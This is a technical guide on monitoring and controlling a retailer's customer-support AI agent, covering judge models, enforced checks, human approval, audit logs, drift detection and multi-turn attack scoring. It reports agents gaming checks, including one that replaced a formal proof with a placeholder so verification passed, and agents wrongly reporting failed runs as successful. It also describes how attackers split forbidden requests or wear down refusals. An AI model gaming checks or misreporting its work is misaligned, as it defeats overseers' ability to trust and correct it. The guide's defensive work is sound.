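If the assistant's model misreads the retailer's refund policy when it writes a reply, it may misread the policy in the same way when it checks that reply. The retailer takes this risk if it uses the same model for both tasks because it already pays for it.

An experiment from August 2026 by Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents fail together. One agent handed its work to another in 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, which the researchers call missions. These included calculating orders and applying refund rules, and code scored the results. The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b, and each of three choices for the second agent got 6,000 missions:

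| Second agent's model | How often it failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either failed |
|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b, the same model | 37.2% | 90.0% |
| ministral-8b, from the same company | 50.8% | 73.6% |
| gemma-3-12b-it, from another company | 36.9% | 79.5% |

The two copies of the same model failed together on 2,177 of the 2,418 missions where at least one failed. Both failed on 36% of all missions, compared with the roughly 15% expected if their failures had been independent.

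Ministral-8b failed on many missions that the first agent got right, which lowers its share (73.6%) and makes it look like the best partner. A fairer measure is how much the odds of the second agent failing rose when the first had failed. Those odds were about 780 times as high when both agents used the same model, 130 times as high with ministral-8b and 110 times as high with Gemma. The difference between ministral-8b and Gemma could be due to chance, so the experiment supports choosing a different model for the second agent but gives no clear reason to prefer one from another company.

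Some of the overlap in failures came from the setup, since a bad handover makes the next agent's work harder. But handovers can't explain all of it, because Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern when agents worked separately. Using a different model for the second agent helped only slightly. When the first agent failed, Gemma also failed in 87% of cases, compared with 92% when the second agent used the same model as the first.

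Neither agent in the experiment was a judge, so the 90% doesn't measure how many of its own errors a model would miss when checking them. Judging a finished reply may be easier than writing it. The models were also small and failed far more often than a leading model would on such tasks. In a smaller run of 1,901 missions with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, Grok failed 33 missions, and the second agent failed all 33 too. Thirty-three failures are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the problem may remain with stronger models.

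Running more copies does not solve the problem either. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that a majority vote among three copies that each fail 39% of the time would still fail about 37% of the time.

The retailer should pick a different model as its judge and test it on the assistant's real mistakes. If staff have found 100 wrong replies, they should count how many of those the judge misses. The judge could miss most of them and still have excellent accuracy on a general test set.

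### Choosing a response

Checks that only report a problem are better than none, but enforced checks are safer. *OPAL* (2026) tested agents that rewrote formal mathematical proofs so that computers could check them faster. One agent replaced a proof with a placeholder, which made checking almost instant because no proof remained to check. The paper counted a result as fabricated if the full set of checks would reject it. Of 27 accepted results, 13 were fabricated when there were no checks, and 2 of 27 were when checks were advisory. With enforced checks, the number was zero by definition. The agents also produced 26 genuine results under enforcement and only 14 without checks, so enforcement did not reduce useful work here.

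Most of the agents that failed in these tests wrongly classified their runs as successful. Telling the model exactly what went wrong may therefore be enough to fix many errors. *Agents as Software* (2026) distinguishes violations that the system can still repair, such as a skipped confirmation, from those it no longer can. Repairable violations call for a correction or a new plan, and the others call for stopping, restarting or bringing in a person.

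The retailer has six main responses, from mildest to most severe:

| Response | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the text in code | Mask a card number in a reply | Changing the meaning of a sentence |
| Regenerate the reply | Discard a false refund promise and ask again | Delay, and a second bad reply |
| Remind the model | Send a wordy reply, then ask for shorter ones | The customer has already seen the mistake |
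| Remove tools | Withhold refunds after a failed identity check | Blocking an honest customer |
| Ask a person | Hold a refund that exceeds the limit | Delay and careless approval |
| End the session | Stop after repeated attempts to open other accounts | Abandoning a customer with an open complaint |

Rewriting works well for fixed patterns. If the layer edits a reply, it should store the edited version and include it in every later request, so that the model and the customer have the same text.

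A request to regenerate should name the error. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents use data before it expires and pass it on unaltered, retried failed tasks with a note about what had gone wrong. Retries did 7.1 percentage points better when the note gave the correct type of error than when it gave a wrong one. The comparison doesn't show how much a correct note improves on a retry without a note. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agent used the wrong name for a field in all four single-chart tasks, and each time it corrected the call after the software rejected it.

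Retries do not always work. In Bhardwaj's original tests of behavioural contracts, the success rate of automatic correction ranged from 17% to 100% across seven models, with the most capable models at 100%. Two attempts followed by a handover is a reasonable limit for the retailer. *ContractBench* also recommends pauses between retries, because rapid ones can exhaust a service's request limit.

The layer can also redirect an action or require one. Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent can replace a blocked call with a safer one, such as a request for a staff review instead of a refund. If a rule requires a confirmation message immediately after each refund, ContrAgent prompts the agent as soon as the refund goes through and rejects any other action until the agent sends the message.

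Before it ends a session, the layer should hand over any open complaint and check for refunds whose outcome is unknown. Otherwise, ending the session to stop one violation could cause another.

### Whether the layer may relax a restriction

Suppose the layer removes the refund tool at turn 12 because a judge flags possible manipulation, and the next ten turns look normal. Researchers disagree about whether software should be able to restore the tool.

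Bhardwaj's contracts, described earlier, allow automatic recovery. Marín and Chaudhary's *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) rules it out. Their framework, RiskGate, estimates how risky an agent's behaviour has become and can tighten its own limits, but its automatic controller can't loosen them. If it can't tighten them further, it stops the agent and waits for a person.

They give two reasons. First, an attacker who learns what triggers a looser limit could trigger it deliberately, and the agent would then appear safe only because the limit had moved. Second, wrongly allowing an action can do more harm than wrongly blocking one. If the layer wrongly blocks a refund, staff can pay it an hour later, but the retailer may never recover money it has sent to a fraudster.

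Bhardwaj and colleagues define recovery in a contract as a corrective action, such as rewriting a reply in the right language. It applies only to soft rules and does not change them. Part of the dispute arises because Marín and Chaudhary misread recovery as loosening a threshold. They would accept contracts if every failure stopped the agent and notified a person, but that would be excessive for a reply that is ten words too long.

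RiskGate is also less strict than its principle suggests. A separate learning process can gradually loosen its thresholds based on accumulated evidence. Marín and Chaudhary consider this compatible with the principle because the process is slow and doesn't react to a single event, but a patient attacker might still influence the evidence.

The stronger objection to a tighten-only layer is the number of false alarms. If 1% of normal turns trigger a false alarm, about a third of normal 40-turn conversations would end under a mistaken restriction. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their controller cannot correct excessive restriction. They report no measured results, and Bhardwaj's tests do not show whether attackers can exploit recovery, so the evidence does not settle whether a layer should allow it.

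The retailer can use both approaches for different things. The layer may correct wording and remind the model without asking anyone. The restriction level in the session record can't fall until a member of staff lowers it, so only reliable checks should raise it, such as three failed identity checks. A single verdict from a judge should lead to a closer check, not a lasting restriction. Giving the assistant its refund tool after a customer passes the identity check is separate from changing the restriction level, because the rule already allows refunds for confirmed customers.

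### Asking a person without wearing them out

Human approval depends on people with limited time and attention, so it may be less safe than it seems. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many agents together will produce more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer given a long block of text under time pressure may simply approve everything. Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports this concern, since even volunteers who had a full log approved many unsafe actions.

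The false-alarm rate largely determines the workload. Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 conversations a week, each 40 turns long. A check that wrongly fires on 1% of turns would produce 4,000 false alarms. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 200 hours, a full working week for five people. If 3% of conversations include a refund above the limit, reviewing those 300 requests would take only 15 hours, but staff could easily miss the dangerous ones among thousands of false alarms.

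The retailer should therefore ask staff to review only actions that they can stop and that matter enough to stop. For the boots, the approver needs the amount, the order, the earlier 150-euro refund, the customer's own words and the rule that triggered the review. A summary by the assistant's model should not replace these facts, because the model may repeat the mistake that caused the request.

If nobody answers in time, the refund should stay on hold and the customer should get an honest estimate of the wait. Approving it by default would let an attacker succeed by choosing a busy hour. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a violation may have happened before the approval request, or that someone may have led the agent to the request through a series of harmless-looking steps. The approver should therefore be able to reject the refund and restrict the rest of the session at the same time.

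### What the log must contain

A useful log lets someone work out later why the layer allowed or stopped an action. Kaul and colleagues propose a "governance receipt" with five parts. For the boots, it could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund 150 euros for the boots, requested by the model at turn 20 |
| Governance | Versions of the refund rule and the approval policy, and the source of the assistant's authority to issue refunds |
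| Judgments | Identity check: permit. Refund limit: review, because the total would be 300 euros |
| Outcome | Held at 15:10, approved by a named employee at 15:14, payment confirmed at 15:15 |
| Signatures | Digital signatures that reveal any later change to the entry |

To rerun an old decision, an auditor needs the version of the rule that applied at the time and the refund total the layer used. For a model judge, the log should also include the judge's name, instructions and answer, because a second run may give a different answer.

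In Kaul and colleagues' design, the agent signs the receipt and the governance service then signs the whole document. The signatures can show that nobody altered the entry, but not that it was correct when recorded. If the layer recorded the wrong total, the signatures would still be valid. Kaul and colleagues have published the design but no test results yet.

The log should include permitted actions as well as blocked ones, so that staff can investigate a refund that the layer wrongly allowed. It should also include checks that timed out. As with the session record, storing references to customer data is safer than storing copies.

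The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. An assistant that looks up orders and issues small refunds is probably not high-risk, so these duties are unlikely to apply to the retailer.

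The original Act applied the duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses on its list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Papers from early 2026, including Kaptein and colleagues', give only the original dates, so a company with a high-risk system should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

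### Three existing tools

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, includes a policy engine based on Cedar, a language for access rules. Marín and Chaudhary describe the engine as stateless, meaning it evaluates each request without any record of earlier behaviour. On its own, it can therefore cap a single refund but not the total refunded across several requests.

The usual workaround is to have another system supply the missing facts. In Cedar, the retailer could write the limit like this:

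```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.total_after > 200 && !context.approved };
```

Cedar compares the numbers, but the retailer's own layer has to calculate `total_after` and confirm the approval from the session record, not from the model. Before using AgentCore for this rule, the retailer would need to check that it can pass those facts to the engine.

AgentAssert is an open-source Python library that implements Bhardwaj and colleagues' contracts. It evaluates each rule in one place and connects to different agent frameworks through small adapters, so the same contract gives the same verdict in each. It can also sit between the application and its tools, so that every tool call and result passes through it, whichever framework the application uses.

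With some frameworks, AgentAssert can inspect a tool's result but cannot stop the tool from running. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this post-action denial and point out that it can only hide the result, so a refund would already have been paid. The library includes a table showing which frameworks let it block actions in advance, which the retailer should consult before choosing one. Its AGPL licence can require a company that modifies the library and offers it over a network to share its source code.

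A much smaller option is agentcontract, a Rust library. docs.rs' *Crate agentcontract* describes contracts that list what an agent must, must not and can do. In the opening example, the application loads a contract from a file, then passes the library the user's input, the finished output and the time taken. The library returns whether the run passed and which violations should block it. Used this way, it can stop a bad reply before the customer reads it, but the retailer would still need a separate check before each refund.

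## Detecting drift within one conversation

The checks described so far compare a single action or reply with a written rule, so they can miss behavioural drift. Suppose the assistant asks for a reason before its first refund, accepts a vague one at turn 15, and by turn 30 offers money back to a customer who only asked about delivery. The total is still below 200 euros, so every refund is within the rules. A drift detector compares recent behaviour with a baseline and raises an alarm when the difference looks too large to be due to chance.

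*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that an agent taking only permitted actions can shift its mix of actions far from where it started without triggering any rule. The paper's 300-step simulation contains no forbidden actions, so it illustrates the proof but doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### What to measure

The retailer could track four things:

| Measure | How the layer computes it | Change it might reveal | Main weakness |
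|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | Soft rules broken per turn | Replies slip into the wrong language | Violations are rare, so 40 turns give little evidence |
| Mix of actions | Shares of refunds, lookups and plain replies among recent actions | Refunds become more common | The customer's needs also change the mix |
| Distance from the opening topic | Comparison of text embeddings | A chat about boots turns into questions about the identity check | Honest customers change topic too |
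| Willingness to comply | Trend in how often the assistant refuses or hedges | The assistant agrees at turn 20 to what it refused at turn 5 | The layer has to recognise a refusal |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the layer can measure the distance between two texts as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

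A detector can also use a reference point other than the opening message. *HoloAegis* (2026) keeps two running averages of the conversation's embeddings, one that adjusts quickly to recent messages and one that adjusts slowly, and raises an alert when the two move apart. If a customer switches from boots to a gift card at turn 5, both averages will have adjusted by turn 30 and the alert will stop. However, if the conversation changes gradually enough, the two averages can shift together without triggering an alert.

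### Combining the measures in one score

The behavioural contracts described earlier combine the first two measures. Bhardwaj and colleagues define drift as:

D = 0.6 × compliance drift + 0.4 × distributional drift

Compliance drift is the weighted share of rules that the agent is breaking. Distributional drift is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the recent mix of actions, P, and the mix in a reference session that followed the contract, Q. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common. To calculate it, the layer averages the two mixes to get M, measures how far each mix is from M, and takes the mean of the two results:

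JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. KL(P, M) is the sum, over all types of action, of P × log<sub>2</sub>(P / M). Suppose the assistant's last 20 actions look like this:

| Action | Reference, Q | Last 20 actions, P | Average, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Order lookup | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Refund | 10% | 30% | 20% |

KL(P, M) is 0.051 and KL(Q, M) is 0.061, so the divergence is 0.056. If the assistant is also breaking one of seven equally weighted rules, compliance drift is 1/7, or 0.143. The score is then:

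D = 0.6 × 0.143 + 0.4 × 0.056 = 0.086 + 0.022 = 0.108

Refunds have tripled, but this adds only a quarter as much to the score as one overlong reply does. The increase might also be due to chance. If refunds still make up 10% of actions in the long run, six or more will appear in about 1% of 20-action windows, and a long chat contains many overlapping windows.

A combined score can also hide a failing part. Marín and Chaudhary give an example with their own index, which averages three safety margins. At one point the fairness margin is on course to run out after 181 more operations, but the other two are healthy, so the index predicts trouble only after 1,219. Logging each part separately, with its own threshold, is safer. Hard rules don't belong in the score, because a single violation requires a response.

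Bhardwaj and colleagues also model how drift changes over time. Drift rises at a constant rate α, recovery reduces it at a rate of γ times its current level, and random noise moves it up or down. Average drift settles at α/γ, which is 0.2 when α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1 per turn. Their design criterion is that γ should exceed α, which keeps average drift below 1. This is a weak guarantee, since D cannot exceed 1 anyway. The model is more useful for showing that faster recovery both lowers average drift and shortens the time needed to return to that average.

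### RiskGate's allow rule

RiskGate, Marín and Chaudhary's framework, includes drift in the decision to allow an action. In principle it allows action x only if:

S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε

S(x) estimates how well the action fits the agent's normal record. B(x) estimates risk that the action alone doesn't reveal, and ε is a safety margin. B(x) has three parts: drift, unequal treatment of customer groups, and sequences of actions that are harmful only in combination. The software runs separate tests instead of literally adding these up and comparing them, and it blocks any action that fails a deciding test.

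RiskGate detects drift by monitoring two channels, the outcomes of the last 300 transactions and the last 200 tool calls. Someone who keeps one channel looking normal may still disturb the other. For each channel, RiskGate calculates the KL divergence of recent activity from a reference mix. To set the threshold, it draws 5,000 random samples from the reference and finds the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed. With two channels, the chance of a false alarm at any one check is at most 1%.

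That figure assumes that each action is independent of the one before. Marín and Chaudhary offer a correction for dependence in their fairness test, under which 300 observations with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours count as only 100. They don't apply it to the drift thresholds, so false alarms could be more frequent in practice.

The windows are also too long for a single support chat, which might contain 15 tool calls. The two channels are better suited to tracking the assistant across many conversations.

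In one of Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800, each just under a $5,000 approval limit. After four transfers, the divergence is 0.002 bits, far below the threshold of 0.085. A separate rule that adds up the transfers blocks the fifth. Similarly, a running total catches the retailer's two 150-euro refunds long before the mix of actions looks unusual. Marín and Chaudhary assumed the numbers in their example and left empirical testing for later work, so nobody yet knows how often RiskGate would detect real drift.

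### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

One broken soft rule means little, but several close together may mean that something has changed. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1950s quality control for adding up such evidence. The retailer would use it like this:

1. Choose a normal violation rate and a worse rate that it wants to catch, such as 2% and 8% of turns.
2. Add ln(0.08 / 0.02) = 1.386 for each turn with a violation, because a violation is four times as likely at the worse rate.
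3. Add ln(0.92 / 0.98) = −0.063 for each clean turn, because a clean turn is slightly less likely at the worse rate.
4. Start at zero, and return to zero whenever the total would become negative. Otherwise a long clean stretch would build up credit that hides a later problem.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 4.

A conversation with violations at turns 6, 14, 21 and 31 would look like this:

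| Turn | Total just before | Total after the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 14 | 0.94 | 2.33 |
| 21 | 1.95 | 3.34 |
| 31 | 2.77 | 4.16, alarm |

This conversation is unusually bad. At a violation rate of 8%, the total rises by an average of only 0.08 × 1.386 − 0.92 × 0.063 ≈ 0.053 per turn, so it would take about 4 / 0.053 ≈ 76 turns to reach 4, but the conversation ends after 40.

Some conversations will trigger the alarm sooner by chance, and a lower threshold will catch more of them. If turns are independent, the chance of an alarm within 40 turns is:

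| Threshold | Violation rate is 8% from the start | Violation rate stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 74% | 13% |

With 10,000 normal conversations a week, the first threshold would produce about 64 false alarms and the second about 1,250. Detection would be worse if the change came at turn 20, because only half the conversation would remain.

The layer can detect changes faster if each turn provides more than a yes or no. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to a risk score between 0 and 1 for each turn. It converts the score r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. If an ordinary turn scores 0.05, a turn that scores 0.2 adds about 1.56 to the running total. Three such turns in a row add about 4.7, although a filter that examined each one separately would probably pass them all. When the total is high but still below the threshold,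 SafeDream runs a further analysis. The retailer could similarly call a slower model judge only then.

Subtracting exactly the harmless average leaves the total in an ordinary conversation with no tendency to fall, so random variation can carry it towards the threshold as the conversation gets longer. Subtracting slightly more than the average prevents this. In the yes-or-no version above, the total already falls on average at a 2% violation rate.

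For a given false-alarm rate, CUSUM minimises the delay before detection, provided that turns are independent and their normal and changed distributions are known. In conversations, neither violations nor false alarms are independent across turns. The model's earlier replies are part of its input, so one answer in the wrong language makes another more likely, and violations tend to cluster. Three violations within five turns are enough to reach a threshold of 4, even if all three repeat the same mistake.

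*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how each turn depends on the turns before it. This is more accurate but requires a model of normal conversations. More simply, the retailer could replay past conversations in full, which keeps the clusters intact, and set the threshold based on the share of normal conversations that cross it.

### When accuracy falls without warning

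A detector also needs an informative signal. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) asked whether a growing conversation makes a model less accurate and whether measures of answer quality give any warning.

The first study used 48 arithmetic word problems and revealed each one piece by piece over four to nine turns. Three models solved them under two conditions, with their own earlier replies in the conversation and with only the user's messages. These are the shares of problems they got right at the end:

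| Model | With its own replies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be chance. Mistral-7B's last-turn replies still tended to request more information, even though the conversation already contained everything needed. Removing the replies also shortened the conversation, so their content may not explain the whole effect.

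The second study used CDR-Stream, a new benchmark of 100-turn conversations. Each turn changes a budget, a warehouse inventory, a laboratory protocol or a project schedule, then asks a question with one exact answer. Şenol adjusted the difficulty for each model, then ran 30 conversations with each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. In one condition the model received the full history, and in the other it received only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state that a program had calculated.

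Models with the full history answered about 60% of questions correctly over turns 1 to 5, but only about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions did not cause this drop. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary. Across all conversations, the summary's advantage ranged from 52 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 59 for Gemma.

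The summary shortened the prompt, removed the model's earlier mistakes and supplied the correct state, so the study can't separate the effects of these three changes. It is still good evidence for sending the model a verified state block, as the retailer's layer already does. Şenol expects a summary to help less when the model writes it itself.

The quality measures barely reflected the collapse. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini with the full history:

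| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency: how often repeated answers agree | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: how rarely one reasoning step contradicts the next | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability: how similar the repeated explanations are | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency rose between turns 6 and 15, while accuracy halved. According to Şenol, this is because a model with the wrong stock count can reason sensibly from it and reach the same wrong answer every time. A dashboard of measures like consistency could therefore look reassuring throughout the failure.

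Şenol then ran five standard drift detectors (CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, EWMA, DDM and ADWIN) on these measures. No measure met all three criteria for an early warning: its alarm had to come before the alarm on accuracy, false alarms had to stay within the target, and the result had to hold across models.

Part of the problem was that the detectors had no healthy baseline, since accuracy with the full history began to fall at turn 1. Şenol therefore also tested them in the summary condition, where accuracy changed mainly when question difficulty changed on schedule. Even when CUSUM tracked accuracy itself, it caught only 6 of 18 conversations with a scheduled change for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. An alarm on coherence fired in 11 of these conversations for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but also in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without a change.

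The design made some of these results worse than necessary. The monitor couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first scheduled change came at turn 34. A later version without this delay caught 13 to 15 of the 18 when it tracked accuracy and 5 to 8 when it tracked coherence. It was still unreliable, with false alarms on accuracy in 3 of Llama's 12 unchanged conversations. A live layer also can't track accuracy directly, because it doesn't have the correct answers. A programming error initially kept ADWIN from firing, but fixing the error did not change the conclusions.

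Short conversations limit how small a drop in accuracy any detector can find. Suppose a model is normally right 80% of the time and the layer checks its last 20 answers once, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Accuracy must fall by at least 24 percentage points, to 56%, for the layer to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it checks at every turn from 34 to 100 and keeps the same overall false-alarm rate, the required drop is 38 points. In simulations of the detectors themselves, the required drop was about 50 points, while the real changes were between 10 and 30. Pooling several conversations makes smaller drops detectable.

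The models in both studies were older or smaller than those a retailer would probably choose now. Şenol tried to include a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, but even the hardest questions were too easy for it, so a current leading model would probably stay accurate on these tasks for much longer than 20 turns. The tasks involve calculation and record-keeping, so the results may not apply to open conversation. In the second study, only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for consistency and stability.

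Şenol didn't test every possible signal of drift. Uncertainty in the model's token probabilities might work, but providers are withdrawing access to them. The retailer could instead ask the question again in a new request that contains only the verified record and the latest message, then compare the two answers. If the order numbers differ, the layer can hold the reply. Şenol proposes this kind of comparison as a next step. Where the record contains the right amount or order number, ordinary code can check the reply against it more cheaply.

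### Scoring risk across a whole conversation

Drift can also come from the customer's side. Someone may split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, wear down the assistant's refusals, or collect personal details one at a time. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this Conversational Risk Accumulation and measure it with three signals:

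- **Topic drift** is the embedding distance between the conversation's opening purpose and its current state.
- **Accumulated information** tracks what the model has disclosed about each person or organisation. Sensitive details count for more, and the score rises faster as a profile nears completion. Two of six details about a person give a factor of (2/6)² = 0.11, and five of six give 0.69.
- **Compliance trend** is the slope of the refusal rate over the last six turns. The signal rises when the model refuses less often.

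Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench, a benchmark of 1,200 conversations with eight user turns each. Half become harmful, and each type of harmful conversation has harmless counterparts on matching topics. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A simple weighted sum of the three signals scored only 0.598. It did worst on conversations that collect personal details, scoring 0.159, so it usually ranked the harmless ones as riskier. Many of these harmless conversations were about famous historical figures and contained more names and places, which the second signal counted as disclosures. The third signal, which recognised refusals by keywords, was also poor, and its labels matched those of the safety model Llama Guard 3 in only 11.5% of a sample.

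Mishra and colleagues therefore trained CRA-Net, a small neural network that takes the signals from each turn as input, along with details such as reply length. It scored 0.993, but when they paraphrased the benchmark's sentences and retrained the network, the score fell to 0.829. A variant trained to ignore the type of threat scored 0.919 on both versions of the benchmark. Neither network learned a general concept of risk. When trained on four types of threat and tested on a fifth, the variant averaged 0.647, and it scored 0.259 on requests split into parts.

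Mishra and colleagues also found a serious flaw in an earlier dataset, CoSafe. Every conversation in its gradual-escalation class has three user turns and every one in the comparison class has one, so a program that only counts turns scores a perfect 1. The weighted sum scored almost as well, but its score fell to 0.083 when they compared the three-turn attacks with harmless three-turn chats. The harmless chats changed topic more, so topic drift made them look riskier. A retailer that relied on topic drift could likewise mistake a customer who asks about boots, then delivery times, then a gift card for an attacker.

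For a test on conversations that people had written, Mishra and colleagues combined 750 of the CoSafe attacks with 222 harmless chats of the same length. They trained CRA-Net only on their synthetic benchmark and compared it with two general safety models that read the whole transcript:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmless chats flagged when catching 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 16% |
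| CRA-Net variant | 0.929 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.695 | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.997 | 100% |

Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.997 is inconsistent with its other figure, that it must flag every harmless chat to catch 90% of attacks. A detector with that false-alarm rate could not have an AUROC above 0.95. If the 0.997 is correct, Qwen3Guard is excellent at ranking attacks above harmless chats, but the retailer would still need to measure the false-alarm rate itself. The attacks and the harmless chats also come from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to separate.

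CRA-Net's AUROC also gives too favourable an impression. At the alarm threshold Mishra and colleagues had set on synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 21% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. Its ranking carried over to the new data much better than its threshold did.

The Qwen3Guard result weakens the case for building a special session scorer. Qwen3Guard is small, freely available and was not trained on CRA-Bench, yet it ranked the conversations better than a detector designed for the task. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this, but recommend CRA-Net where an operator needs a fast score at every turn and an explanation of which signal rose. A safety model can also run on the transcript so far after every turn, although it may explain its verdicts less clearly.

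The speed advantage is also doubtful. CRA-Net takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, but computing its signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn, rising to 407 at 32 turns because the code recomputes them from the first turn each time. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds for a whole eight-turn transcript. Mishra and colleagues say Qwen3Guard takes about a second, but their timing table has no measurement for it.

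Cost may not be a strong objection to a model judge either, although Mishra and colleagues consider GPT-4o-mini too slow and expensive for wide use. The model ranked the benchmark's conversations perfectly for about $0.0003 each, so checking 10,000 such conversations once would cost about $3. Longer chats and checks at every turn would cost more.

The retailer should therefore start with an existing safety model or a judge that reads the whole conversation, and build its own scorer only if that performs better on its own chats. The comparison needs to include the retailer's own risks, because a customer who spends ten messages figuring out how the identity check works may never write anything that a general safety model has learned to treat as harmful.

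## Detecting a change in the model behind the API

One conversation is too short to reveal a modest change in behaviour. A change in the model affects many conversations, so the retailer can look for it by analysing them together. It can also send the model the same test prompts on a schedule. It needs to do this even if its own software stays the same, because the provider changes the software behind the API.

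### How behaviour changes under a fixed name

The easiest cause of model changes to avoid is the use of an alias, a model name that the provider points at its newest version. In October 2025, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* said that aliases typically move to a new version within a week of its release, and advised companies to name a specific version in production. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, names since the Claude 4.6 generation refer to one fixed version even without a date. Some older names without a date, such as `claude-opus-4-5`, are still aliases.

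A fixed version has fixed weights, but the provider can still change the software that serves it. Anthropic says this software includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that selects each token. It tells customers that an update to this software is the most likely cause of unexpected behaviour when a model's name has not changed. For example, Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* on 3 November 2026 that text from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, and both models kept their names.

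The provider's own filters can also change what customers see. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the API returns an ordinary success code with a stop reason of "refusal", so a dashboard that counts only errors would miss a rise in refusals. A developer can have another model answer instead. This option is off on the API unless the developer turns it on, and in its "default" mode Anthropic picks the replacement. The retailer should specify any replacement itself and log which model answered.

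Retirement is easier to notice because requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its notice on 30 September 2026 and retired on 30 November. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude set their own retirement dates. If the retailer's gateway automatically tries another model after an error, a retirement can change the model without the retailer noticing.

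### What happened at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows how hard such changes are to find, even for the provider. Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, the router sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
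- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- Code deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User reports conflicted because each fault affected different platforms at different rates. Routing was "sticky", so a customer sent to the wrong server was likely to stay on it. On Amazon Bedrock, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of requests.

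The retailer should therefore repeat its test prompts, spread them over the day in separate conversations, and send them through the same platform as its customers' messages. Its existing rule that replies must be in the customer's language would have caught some of the stray characters.

### Running a fixed set of test prompts

The procedure has six steps:

1. Name a fixed version of both the assistant's model and the judge.
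2. Save about 20 complete requests, including the system prompt, tool definitions and earlier messages. Some should ask for a refund above the limit or an account lookup before the identity check, and a few should come from turn 30 of a long chat.
3. Send each request 100 times over a week to measure ordinary variation.
4. From then on, send each request ten times a day, without carrying out any tool calls the model makes.
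5. Every ten days, compare the latest 100 answers to each request with the original 100.
6. Before switching to a new version, run these requests and the layer's own tests on it.

The third step matters because models vary even when nothing has changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. This table gives the number of different answers as a share of all runs:

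| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, identical prompt | 24% | 9% |
| Temperature 0, slightly reworded prompt | 57% | 27% |
| Temperature 0.7, identical prompt | 99% | 99% |

At 24%, a prompt sent 30 times would get about seven different answers. The models are small and old, and Nicholson measured only wording, so two answers with the same meaning counted as different. Many current models no longer accept a temperature setting, so the retailer should expect the wording to change on nearly every run. It should instead compare what the assistant did, such as which tool it called and for what amount.

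Suppose the test customer asks for a refund that needs approval, and code sorts the answers into three groups:

| Answer | First 100 | Latest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Says a colleague must approve it | 92 | 78 |
| Promises the refund | 3 | 16 |
| Hands over the chat | 5 | 6 |

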